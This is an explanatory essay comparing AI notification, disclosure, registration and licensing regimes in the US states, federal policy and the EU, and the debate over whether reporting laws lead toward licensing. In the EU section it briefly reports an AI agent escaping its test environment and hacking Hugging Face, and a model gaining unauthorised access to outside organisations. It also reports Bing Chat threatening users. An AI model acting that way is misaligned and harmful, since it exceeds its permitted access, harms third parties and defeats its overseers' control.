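# Do AI notification laws lead to licensing or take its place?

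## What notification without approval power means

An AI notification law requires the developer of a highly capable model to tell a government about a planned large training run, an upcoming release, or a problem with a model. Under licensing, the developer may not act until an authority approves. Since 2023, the United States federal government, the European Union, and the states of California, New York and Illinois have each adopted some form of notification. None of these measures requires developers to get official approval before training or releasing a model.

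These laws apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Developers train them by adjusting billions of numerical parameters, called weights, over weeks or months of computation. Nobody can measure a model's danger in advance with much confidence, so legislators mostly identify frontier models by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The threshold is 10^26 operations in the American laws and 10^25 in the European one.

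OpenAI openly argued for licensing powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Lawmakers then moved away from that idea. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. A year later he signed SB 53, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described as much narrower than its predecessor and "very light-touch". CSIS found the same pattern across the states, where the heaviest bills failed and those close to existing industry practice became law. People disagree about whether these lighter laws lead to licensing or take its place, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what lies between the two.

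### From disclosure to licensing

A hypothetical company reserves chips on 10 January for a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations. It plans to start training on 1 March, finish on 30 June and release the model on 1 September. Five arrangements could apply to it, and they differ in who must act, by when, and what happens if the authority does nothing.

Public disclosure is the weakest form of notification. The company must publish a report on the model by release day, but it owes no one earlier notice. For example, it could post a document about its safety tests on 1 September and let customers start using the model the same morning. No authority has a task to perform, so official inaction can't delay the release. An official alarmed by the report has roughly the same options as a journalist, plus any powers that other laws provide.

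Under notification, the company must write to an authority. Suppose the letter is due within two weeks of the company knowing that its training run will cross the threshold. The company knew on 10 January, so it must write by 24 January. The authority then has five weeks' warning of the training run and seven months' warning of the release, and it can ask questions, brief ministers or warn the company in private. But the company has met its duty once it sends the letter, and training can start on 1 March even if nobody at the authority has read it. An information-only regime like this gives the authority no power to delay, refuse or set conditions on what the company proposes.

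A waiting period, or standstill, sets a date before which the company may not begin. If the period is 60 days, a company that notifies the authority on 24 January cannot start its training run until 25 March, so it must either notify earlier or start later. If the authority does nothing, the company may begin when the period ends. A waiting period alone gives officials time to persuade the company, go to court, or issue an emergency order under another statute if they have one, but no right to refuse the run.

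If the authority also has the power to object, then before 25 March it may forbid the run or attach conditions to it, such as better protection of the weights against theft. The burden is still on the authority, which has 60 days to find the problem, write a reasoned decision and be ready to defend it before a judge. If it does not respond, the company may still proceed.

Under licensing, the authority's silence blocks a run instead of allowing it. The company applies and has to show whatever the statute demands, and if the authority has not decided by 1 March, the run cannot start until it approves. An understaffed agency therefore lets everything through under an objection system and holds everything up under a licensing system. That difference probably matters more than how strict the standards are, since a lenient licensing authority and an exacting objector might pass the same models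 when both have enough staff.

Two complications do not fit on this scale. First, a waiting period can apply only to something that has not yet happened, so adding one cannot turn an accident-reporting law into licensing. To strengthen such a law, legislators would have to give whoever receives the report an emergency power to halt the model. Second, a state may severely punish a missing or late report and still have no power to stop the model.

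### Where the main regimes stand

| Regime and status | Place on the scale | What goes to whom | Before or after training and release | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of October 2023; President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 | Notification | Training plans, security of weights and safety-test results, to the federal government | Before, during and after training | Read and ask |
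| US Commerce Department proposal of September 2024; never final | Notification | The same matters, to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security | Every quarter, looking six months ahead | Send questions that companies must answer |
| California SB 53; in force since 1 January 2026 | Public disclosure, with notification of internal risks and incidents | Model report to the public; risk summaries and incidents to the Office of Emergency Services | Model report at or before release; incidents within 15 days | Review and pass on; the attorney general may seek fines |
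| New York RAISE Act, as amended; in force from 1 January 2027 | As California, plus registration of companies | As California, but to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Registration before any activity; model report at or before release; incidents within 72 hours | Review, pass on, and add reporting duties by rule; the attorney general may seek fines |
| Illinois SB 315; in force from 1 January 2027, with framework and audits from 2028 | As New York, plus yearly outside audits | As New York, but to the state emergency agency and the attorney general | As New York; audits yearly | Review, pass on and see redacted audits; the attorney general may seek fines |
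| EU AI Act; notification since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Notification, with separate later powers | Proof that a model meets the threshold, to the European Commission | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that the model will meet it | Classify the model; separately, demand information, restrict, withdraw or recall |

The oldest of these, Executive Order 14110, is also the only American measure on the list that gave a government notice of a training run itself. President Biden based its reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the federal government, among other things, collect information from industry. Companies that were developing a qualifying model, or meant to, had to report their current and planned training, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers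 try to get a model to do harm. Under the Commerce Department's proposed rule, companies would have reported each quarter any qualifying run under way or planned for the next six months. The imagined company would have had to include its March run in the first report after it made the plan. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. CSIS traces the computing thresholds in later state bills to Biden's order. The nearest federal successor, an executive order of June 2026, is voluntary.

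Under California's law, by contrast, the state may lawfully learn of a new model at the same moment as customers do. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, requires a developer to publish its report "before, or concurrently with" deploying the model. The imagined company therefore has nothing due in January or March, and its report of 1 September is on time. Every frontier developer must list details such as intended uses and restrictions. One with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as expert-level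 help with a biological weapon.

Deployment means making the model available to others, so a company that keeps a model for its own use publishes no report about it. The legislature covered that gap by requiring large developers to notify the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. They must send it a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them, and to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The office must review the incident reports and may pass them to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies, but it has no further powers over them. In its findings, the legislature gives one purpose of reporting as enabling government to "monitor, assess, and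 respond effectively", but the means of responding have to come from another law.

One provision of SB 53 goes beyond disclosure. A large developer must write and publish a safety framework, and the attorney general may seek up to $1 million per violation if the company breaks it. A company that had promised never to release a model above a certain level of risk could therefore be fined for releasing one. But the company writes the framework itself and can change it, provided that it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) gives 1 January 2026 as SB 53's start date, which makes it the only one of the three state laws that already applies.

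New York followed the same template. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to an alert from the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates a registration requirement, though its wording resembles licensing. No large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement on file and payment of its share of the office's costs. The company must give its names and addresses, its main owners and three contact persons, but it need not describe any model. The statute gives the office no procedure for rejecting a complete and truthful filing. The penalty for not filing, as codified in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year,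 on top of any other liability. By definition, the companies covered take in more than $500 million.

Still, New York's office, unlike California's, may add reporting duties by rule where it finds that they would serve safety and transparency. If the office finds the information inadequate, it can require more without going back to the legislature. From 2028 it must also write a yearly report that includes any changes to the law it recommends. The rulemaking clause doesn't mention delaying or refusing a model, so the office can use it only to require more information.

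Illinois has gone furthest of the three states in checking what companies report. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law repeats the registration rule, with yearly renewal, and adds an annual audit by an independent third party. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the company has substantially complied, including with its own framework. The company sends the state a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Neither California nor New York requires an audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. Because the audit is yearly, its findings may well reach the state long after a model has gone on sale.

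The Illinois statute sets 1 January 2027 as the date for registration and 1 January 2028 as the date for the framework and the audit. It sets no delayed start for reports on new models or incidents, which suggests that these begin when the law takes effect in 2027, although one passage in Davis Wright Tremaine's summary places them in 2028.

### The European Union's mixed case

The EU requires notice to a government earlier than any of the state laws do. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, in the version consolidated to 27 July 2026, the provider of a general-purpose model must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold for "systemic risk", or after it becomes known that it will. PPC Land reports that the threshold is 10^25 operations of cumulative training. *Recital 112*, from the Act's preamble as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains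 that training on this scale takes planning and computing allocated in advance, so companies can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* therefore tells providers to notify when they are developing such a model. The imagined company's letter would be due on 24 January.

The Commission uses the notification to classify the model. The company may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission may also designate a model that nobody has notified, and it keeps a public list. Classification brings further duties on safety and security. But Article 52 contains no standstill, so on this point the EU requires only notification. The company may train while the Commission reviews the notification, and it may continue if the Commission never replies.

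The case is mixed because the European Commission also has powers that do not depend on the notice. By its own timetable, it has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, though providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists evaluating models, restricting access to them, and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said on 11 September that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), who reported the briefing in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, describes recall as the sharpest instrument in the Act and notes that the Commission had not previously raised it publicly over specific incidents.

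The Commission has used the mildest of these powers. According to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, it sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, under the heading "Simple request for information" (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, spoke of requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Euronews reported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), that these went to OpenAI and Anthropic after two incidents in the summer, in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations without permission. The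 AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. No restriction, withdrawal or recall appears to have followed by early December 2026.

In that episode, the questions were prompted by the accidents and not by a notice under Article 52, which is consistent with the law's design. Unlike an authority with the power to object, which must act by a deadline while the company waits, the Commission can act at any time and the company can proceed in the meantime. If the Commission learned of the imagined run on 24 January, it could in principle demand documents, evaluate the model and move to restrict it before September, but it would have to work faster than the company. It could still order a withdrawal after September. That would accomplish a lot if the model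 ran on the company's own servers, but very little if thousands of people had already downloaded its weights.

### Two questions that are easy to run together

People who ask whether notification leads to licensing are often asking two questions at once. The political question is whether passing a notification law makes legislators, officials and companies more willing to adopt licensing or makes them lose interest in it. The evidence on that is in votes, budgets, lobbying and the history of other industries, and the content of any particular notice hardly matters. The other question is what the law allows a regulator to do about the model in the notice, which depends on dates and legal powers and can largely be settled by reading the statute.

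Whether a notification law can stop a dangerous release and whether it leads to licensing are separate questions. SB 53 gives California no means of stopping the release of 1 September, yet the staff who read its reports might within a few years persuade the legislature to pass a law that does. Europeans may never see a need for licensing because the EU already gives its regulator real powers over a model after notification. Evidence that a notification law could not have stopped a dangerous model therefore does not show that the law prevents licensing later. Even if licensing does follow in 2030, it will come too late for the models that companies release before then.

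## The view that notification is a first step toward regulation

People who defend notification as a first step expect a government that has read notification reports for several years to regulate AI competently if it ever has to. They doubt that a government without that experience could do so quickly. They do not expect a report itself to stop a dangerous model.

People who hold this view make three claims. The first is that reports give officials knowledge that only the companies would otherwise have. The second is that handling the reports trains a public office and gives specialists a reason to work there. The third is that legislators can add stronger powers to an existing duty faster than they can build a new regime. Each claim could be true without the others. For example, an office might learn a great deal from the reports but never gain the power to act on them.

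Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make the broadest version of the case. The two are researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, and they advise governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate later. They start from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years.
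2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what harm it might cause, or how best to govern it.
3. A technology of such military importance will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. The institutions that could provide this oversight take years to build.

The argument depends mostly on the last of these. Suppose an agency needs three years to recruit specialists, set up secure systems and learn to test models, and the danger becomes obvious one year before it does serious damage. An agency founded when the danger becomes obvious would be ready two years after the damage, however large its budget. These figures are invented, but the agency would be late whenever preparation takes longer than the warning period.

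Winter and Bullock expect little warning, because institutions have often misjudged exponential growth. For more than a decade, the International Energy Agency predicted that solar power would level off or decline, while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year. So they want governments to build capacity before it is clearly needed, and to spend almost without limit on it. They think the stakes justify paying for even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing. They worry about lost innovation rather than the expense.

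### What only the companies know

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, explains why regulators can't study a frontier model the way they can study a car, by buying one and crashing it. Companies keep their data and training methods secret, university researchers can't afford to reproduce the largest models, and there is no established science for predicting what a model will do from how its developer built it. Officials can test a model through its public interface, but they won't learn how often real users ask a given kind of question, or whether the company has altered the model since the test. Hadfield calls this a problem of legibility, a term from the political scientist James Scott. She thinks states can't govern frontier models until they have something like the registers of landholders that they needed before they could tax land.

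Hadfield had proposed such a register three years earlier. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that developers tell the government, in confidence, about the size, training methods, training data and known capabilities of any model somewhat more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. The company would keep the weights. Hadfield's later version adds the safety tests the developer has run and what it knows about the risks. The developer would not have to pass any test or meet any standard. She set the threshold at the point where the government starts to lack information about models, which may be well below the point where they become dangerous.

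A common argument against regulating AI is that the evidence of harm is still too thin. Governor Newsom made a version of this argument when he vetoed SB 1047, saying that California's approach must rest on empirical evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone what they call substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems. But they think it is a reason to hurry with process regulation, which governs how developers work and includes duties to register, document and report. If legislators wait for evidence before adopting the rules that would produce it, they will continue to see mainly what companies choose to publish. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a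 report on its cause.

Voluntary disclosure has a further weakness, according to Casper and colleagues, because lawyers advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products in case an opposing attorney reads the document to a jury. A duty to assess risks and record the results can therefore create information that a company would otherwise have avoided creating, as well as move information from the company to the state. Casper and colleagues list fifteen measures of this kind, from model registration to incident reports. By their count, the United States had fully adopted one by February 2025, a government AI safety institute.

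These writers disagree about who should read the documents. Hadfield would keep the registry's contents within government. Casper and colleagues want redacted versions made public so that outsiders and courts can compare companies' precautions. Winter and Bullock would make harmless material public and send sensitive material to a secure office. The choice matters because the pressure on companies to do careful work comes largely from knowing that someone competent may read the result. If the registry is confidential, only the registry's staff can apply that pressure.

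### Learning by handling reports

Winter and Bullock expect an agency that starts early to get practice in collecting, analysing and sharing sensitive files before much depends on it. They think an agency that starts only when transformative AI has arrived will make worse decisions and handle trade secrets less safely, so companies also benefit from the early practice. Hadfield wants the government to staff the registry with this in mind and hopes it will become the "seed crystal" for whatever agencies later prove necessary.

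A registry's staff could also compare findings across companies, which no developer can do because each can only guess what its competitors have found. Suppose one company reports that its new model can plan an attack on a power grid, and the other developers have never tested for that ability. Officials with access to every company's files could notice this and ask the others to run the test. This would be useful even if the officials had no power to refuse a model, as long as they had enough skill to see that the finding matters.

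The claim that reports attract skilled staff has less support. Winter and Bullock treat hiring as a separate problem and describe the American and European governments as struggling with it. Private employers may pay many times a government salary, and official recruitment is slow. Winter and Bullock propose higher pay, more specialists than the present rules require, and a reserve corps of outside experts the government could call on in an emergency.

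The UK's AI Security Institute, the public body they most admire for its expertise, has roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart. Casper and colleagues recorded no registration duty in the UK in early 2025 and described the country's whole approach up to then as non-statutory. The institute seems to have built its expertise through funding and model testing, without a notification law. A reporting duty may give skilled people information to work with, but the British case suggests that it isn't what attracts them.

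The argument also fits awkwardly with the laws that legislators have passed. Winter and Bullock think most American states lack the means to process detailed confidential reports securely, so they would leave reporting to the federal government and let the states require only public disclosure. But the federal reporting duty is gone, and compulsory reports in the United States now go only to state offices, such as California's disaster agency. If handling reports builds expertise, much of it will build up in offices that Winter and Bullock consider poorly suited to the job.

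### Adding powers to an existing duty

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge gave the most detailed account of how notification could grow into approval. He began with four duties that governments were then introducing and sketched how each might develop as models became more dangerous.

| What companies report at first | What regulators could add | Where it could lead |
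|---|---|---|
| Planned frontier training runs | A risk assessment before each run | Preapproval of particular runs |
| Protection of sites and weights | Stricter, codified standards | Support from intelligence agencies against hostile states |
| Large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs | Anonymised usage reports to auditors | Inspections by regulators |
| Results of the company's own safety tests | Tests by independent bodies | Official authorisation of high-risk releases |

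Under the approach in the top row, the imagined company with a training run planned for 1 March would at first only have to give notice of the run. Later, it would also have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the run is acceptably safe, much as nuclear power plant operators do. Later still, the regulator would have to find the safety case convincing before the run could start. Belfield compares this last stage with the approval that regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

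The company's paperwork hardly changes between the last two stages, but in the final stage it can't start the run until the regulator approves it. Belfield is probably right that sharing a risk assessment adds little to the cost of a run that a company has already spent months planning. Requiring approval is a much larger step because it gives the regulator a veto, and experience with the smaller steps doesn't show that a legislature would take this one.

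Belfield expects the structures already in place to "generate their own internal incentives and pressures" for closing loopholes. This did not happen in the United States. Four months after Belfield's paper, dated September 2024, President Trump revoked the order that contained the American versions of all four duties. The sequence also depends on the best models continuing to need enormous amounts of computing power. If developers learned to train dangerous models with much less, a duty tied to huge training runs would not cover them, and Belfield says his proposals would then be much less compelling.

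The state laws offer better evidence of growth. Winter and Bullock say that once reporting is established, the next step is auditing, in which auditors check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. In under a year, state laws moved in the direction the theory predicts, from California's disclosure rules to New York's registration and then Illinois's yearly audits. But each new requirement came from a different state. The laws have so far become better at obtaining information, but none gives an official the power to refuse a model, so they are still some way short of licensing.

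An existing regime can speed up later action if legislators let an agency update its terms. SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run behind one of the leading reasoning models. Winter and Bullock point out that California would have needed a new bill to correct the figure, whereas an agency could have changed it by rule. They also favour if-then rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs. Legislators pass these rules in advance, so they do not have to assemble a majority during an emergency. For example, a legislature could decide in 2027 that a 60-day waiting period will apply once independent testers find that any model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon.

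Hadfield and colleagues would give the registry itself a stronger power by making it unlawful to use an unregistered model. Hadfield later developed this into what she calls an off-switch. Commercial customers would have to check that a model is registered, perhaps every time their software sends it a request. If officials learned of a serious danger, they could suspend the registration, and law-abiding customers would have to stop using the model at once. Companies would still not need approval to register. But the government would have a power very close to an emergency order from the first day, so her registry would be more than an information-only regime. New York's registration law is much weaker because it covers companies, not individual models.

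### Who wants licensing, and who wants only the option

Belfield comes closest to wanting notification to lead eventually to approval. He writes mostly about what "could" happen, but his stated goal is a stable state in which governments can be sure that nobody is developing or releasing an excessively risky system. Regulators would provide that assurance through approval of training runs and releases.

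Hadfield and colleagues call registration an important foundation for licensing where the public and policymakers see a need for it, for example with models that might manage the power grid. They also say that disclosure and auditing may be enough. By 2026 Hadfield was proposing a different kind of licensing, in which the government would license competing private regulators. Each regulator would turn official safety goals into technical requirements for the developers that signed up with it.

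Winter and Bullock reject licensing for now. They think a regime like the one for new medicines, in which a company must prove safety first, would probably do more harm than good while so little is known. They want governments to have the option of strict regulation but hope it is never used in a hurry. If companies still did nothing more than file reports in 2035, Belfield would presumably see an unfinished programme. Winter and Bullock could count it as a success, provided officials had studied the reports, found no need for stricter rules, and been able to act if they had found one.

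Casper and colleagues respond to the objection that reporting duties are a slippery slope toward licensing, though they do not say whether licensing should follow. They argue that if process rules ever lead to substantive ones, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not need protection from information about the products it uses. This is a good answer to a company that fears reporting will lead automatically to licensing. But it should worry anyone who is counting on that outcome, because it will happen only if somebody reads the reports, finds them alarming and wins a vote.

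### What an option is worth

An example with made-up numbers shows why a weak rule can be valuable. Suppose a government must decide in two years whether to regulate a new kind of model. There is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case it will do $100 billion of damage if unregulated. Regulation would prevent all the damage but cost $30 billion in lost innovation, whether or not the model was dangerous.

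| Policy in two years' time | Loss if the model is safe (80%) | Loss if it is dangerous (20%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not regulate | $0 | $100 billion | $20 billion |
| Regulate in any case | $30 billion | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Regulate only if reports show danger | $0 | $30 billion | $6 billion |

A government without information can only choose between the first two policies. It should leave the model alone, because an expected loss of $20 billion is better than a certain loss of $30 billion. If a reporting rule adopted today at a cost of $1 billion would reveal whether the model is dangerous, the government could follow the third policy. Its expected loss, including the cost of the rule, would fall from $20 billion to $7 billion.

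The reports need not be perfect to be useful. If they revealed only half of the dangerous cases and raised no false alarms, the expected loss would be $13 billion, or $14 billion including the cost of the rule. That is $6 billion less than the expected loss with no rule.

All of this value comes from cases where officials would have left the model alone but regulate it after learning that it is dangerous. For that to happen, the information must arrive while regulation is still possible, and somebody with the authority to regulate must be willing to do it. If either condition fails, the government has spent $1 billion and still faces the same expected loss of $20 billion.

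If both conditions hold, the rule with perfect reports saves $14 billion before its own cost. It therefore pays for itself if the chance that both hold is better than one in fourteen, or about 7%. With the half-blind reports it saves $7 billion, and the chance must be better than one in seven. This helps explain why people who are quite pessimistic about politics can still support a cheap reporting rule.

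The example leaves out the two years of waiting. If the model could do its damage in the first year, the reports would come too late to help, and the case for regulating immediately would be stronger. Winter and Bullock concede that people who see more danger at present than they do may reasonably want stricter rules now.

### Keeping the choice open

A government can lose the option to regulate later. For example, if a company publishes a model's weights or a foreign state steals them, no domestic regulator can take the model back. This is why Winter and Bullock propose better security at AI companies, among other measures.

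Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, can also remove the choice. In June 2025 Congress considered a ban on enforcing most state AI laws, originally for ten years, before the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Winter and Bullock opposed the ban because it would have put nothing in place of the laws it blocked. They argue that because Congress passes so few laws (only 27 in 2023), a broad ban would be hard to reverse and substantial federal rules would be unlikely to follow. They accept that federal law should eventually displace some state law, but only after Congress has decided what the federal rule is.

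They have a similar worry about strict regulation. They argue that regulatory regimes are hard to change, so a government that adopts the wrong licensing system today may be unable to get rid of it later. That is a fair reason for caution, but it applies to reporting laws as well. If regimes tend to keep their original form, a law that requires only reports may never be expanded into licensing.

### Whether anyone will act

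The other condition is that somebody must be willing to regulate. Because of this condition, critics charge that the approach suits the AI industry and that the political will to use the new capacity may never come.

AI companies do seem comfortable with notification. When the Commerce Department proposed its reporting rule in 2024, none of the AI companies it would have covered objected to the basic idea, according to Winter and Bullock, though OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the details. Winter and Bullock estimate that the whole burden would be about five companies each sending an email every few months. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI that he agreed with all of the recommendations in Winter and Bullock's essay and had advocated many of them himself. But he doubted that the new powers would stay as mild as they expect, a concern that libertarian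 critics share.

Bullock (2026) answers that a capable government would be good for both companies and the public. If AI advances quickly and the public suddenly demands regulation, companies may be glad to face officials who can take competent, targeted action. He describes the alternative as an unprepared government that passes harsh rules in a panic, hurting the industry without protecting anyone. Bullock doesn't deny that the approach suits industry, but he argues that this is no reason to reject it. He is right about that, but a company might also support reporting because it expects nothing stronger to follow, and his answer doesn't rule that out.

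Winter and Bullock respond to doubts about political will partly by forecasting that a substantive response could become "politically inevitable" if transformative AI is imminent and people can see serious dangers. Their own account of Congress gives some reason to doubt this. They observe that hardly anyone publicly opposes more testing of AI models, yet legislators have treated a bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal to set up a federal testing regime as a gesture with no serious chance of passing. If Congress will not enact a measure that few people oppose, it is hard to be confident that it would pass one that the companies were fighting.

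They also reply that California, New York and the EU have adopted transparency or reporting rules, while a treaty against frontier development or a moratorium on data centres is unrealistic in the near future. They say people who want those stricter measures can support reporting now and keep campaigning for the rest. Bullock adds that even someone who thinks this approach is too weak should prefer it to the status quo.

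This is the better of the two replies, because it does not depend on a prediction about what voters will demand. But it assumes that passing a reporting law does not lower the chance of stronger rules. Suppose that the danger in the example would have come to light anyway, perhaps through a whistleblower, and that by then the reporting law had convinced legislators that they had already dealt with AI. The law would then have made stronger rules less likely, and that harm would far exceed the $1 billion it cost.

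## The view that notification takes the place of regulation

Critics of notification consider this kind of harm likely. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argued that weak regulation that legitimises the AI industry is as harmful as none. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies. In June 2025, when they were writing, Congress was considering the ban on state AI laws, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had just called in the *New York Times* for the industry to be regulated. The three feared that Congress would drop the ban and instead pass something like Amodei's proposal, a federal law that required basic disclosures and stopped the states from requiring more.

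There are four ways in which a weak law could keep out a strong one:

1. Relief of pressure: voters and legislators feel that they have dealt with the problem and stop asking for more.
2. Legitimation: a company that files its papers with the state appears to have the state's approval.
3. Strategic support: companies back the weak law because they expect it to head off a stronger one.
4. Displacement: a weak federal law overrides stronger state laws.

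Displacement differs from the others because it doesn't require anyone to change their mind. If the federal law contains a clause that preempts the state law, a judge will strike down the state law however much the public likes it.

### A compliant company with no safety measures

The best illustration of legitimation comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that supports regulating AI. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (November 2025), ARI pointed out that SB 53 sets no minimum for the safety framework a company must write. A company could write, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. If the imagined company published such a framework with its model report on 1 September, it could truthfully tell customers that it complied with California's frontier AI law.

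ARI lists three other gaps. California has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, so it has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. No agency can update the law's main requirements without the legislature. And if a company discovers a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on sale, SB 53 doesn't require the company to reduce the risk.

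Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit*, a critical commentary on SB 53, similarly objects that the law expects companies to describe what they do but not to prove that it works. According to the commentary, such a law would not have prevented Chernobyl, "but it would have created an appearance of regulatory oversight."

That appearance could matter a good deal. Americans trust the government about twice as much as they trust Anthropic to judge whether a model is safe, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?*, a report on a June 2026 poll. People who mistook a filing for an official judgment would therefore give it more weight than the company's own word.

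In the survey behind *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), people who trusted AI companies more were less willing to support regulation. For stronger regulation, the link disappeared once the analysis controlled for how dangerous people thought AI was. Trust in the companies therefore seems to lower support for strict rules mainly by making AI look safer. This evidence is indirect, but a filing that made a company look safer could have the same effect.

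But the survey also found that people who trusted the government more were more willing to support both soft and strong regulation. If a notification law made the government seem competent to handle AI, it might increase demand for stricter rules. The survey measured existing attitudes and did not test how a notification law changes them, so it can't show which effect is larger.

Neither ARI nor the Stanford Law School commentary rejects disclosure. ARI calls SB 53 a good first step, and the commentary calls it a start. Even Brennan and colleagues consider disclosure necessary and urgent. They object mainly to a law that stops at disclosure and prevents others from going further.

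### Experiments on small measures and large ones

Relief of pressure is the easiest of the four to test, because researchers can offer people a weak measure and see whether they still want a strong one. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested how voters, environmental activists and government officials responded to voluntary environmental programmes, in which companies promise to restrain their own behaviour. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

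That last result should worry supporters of notification. A law can cover all the large companies from the start, while a voluntary programme may leave some out. If people relax when the whole industry takes part, a mandatory scheme could reduce pressure for stronger rules more than a voluntary one does.

Three behavioural scientists at American universities published six more experiments in 2019. Their weak measure was a nudge, which changes the default choice without forbidding the alternatives. Power companies would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. The strong measure was a carbon tax of $40 a ton.

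In the first three experiments, participants imagined they were policymakers. Some could only accept or reject the tax, while others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Both groups could adopt the tax, so lower support for it in the second group suggests that the nudge had taken its place. In the later experiments, some participants decided on the nudge first and others decided on the tax first.

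| Participants and test | Support for the tax alone, or decided first | Support for the tax with the nudge available, or decided first | Statistically significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 people recruited online | 70% | 55% | Yes |
| 401 people recruited online | 72% | 63% | No |
| 399 from the same pool, with the tax's costs spelled out | 46% | 38% | No |
| 402 people recruited online | 45% | 26% | Yes |
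| 400 from the same pool, with an unrelated nudge on pensions | 44% | 44% | No |
| 409 people recruited online, order of decisions varied | 61% | 43% | Yes |
| 321 former students of a public policy school, order varied | 76% | 59% | Yes |
| 379 people recruited online, order varied | 70% | 60% | No |

Support for the tax fell in every comparison that involved the climate nudge, though three of the falls were too small to rule out chance. When the researchers pooled their climate results, the average effect was 0.30 standard deviations, which is fairly small but clearly different from zero. The pension nudge had no effect on support for the carbon tax, which suggests that people weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once.

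Two further findings are relevant to legislators. Support for the tax also fell among the former policy students, more than half of whom had held jobs in which they influenced public policy. But people who decided on the tax first were just as willing to adopt the nudge afterwards.

In the last experiment, the researchers told some participants that the nudge would have only a small effect on total emissions. Support for the tax went back up from 60% to 72%, while support for the nudge hardly changed. People seem to have treated the nudge as a substitute partly because they hoped it would do more than it could.

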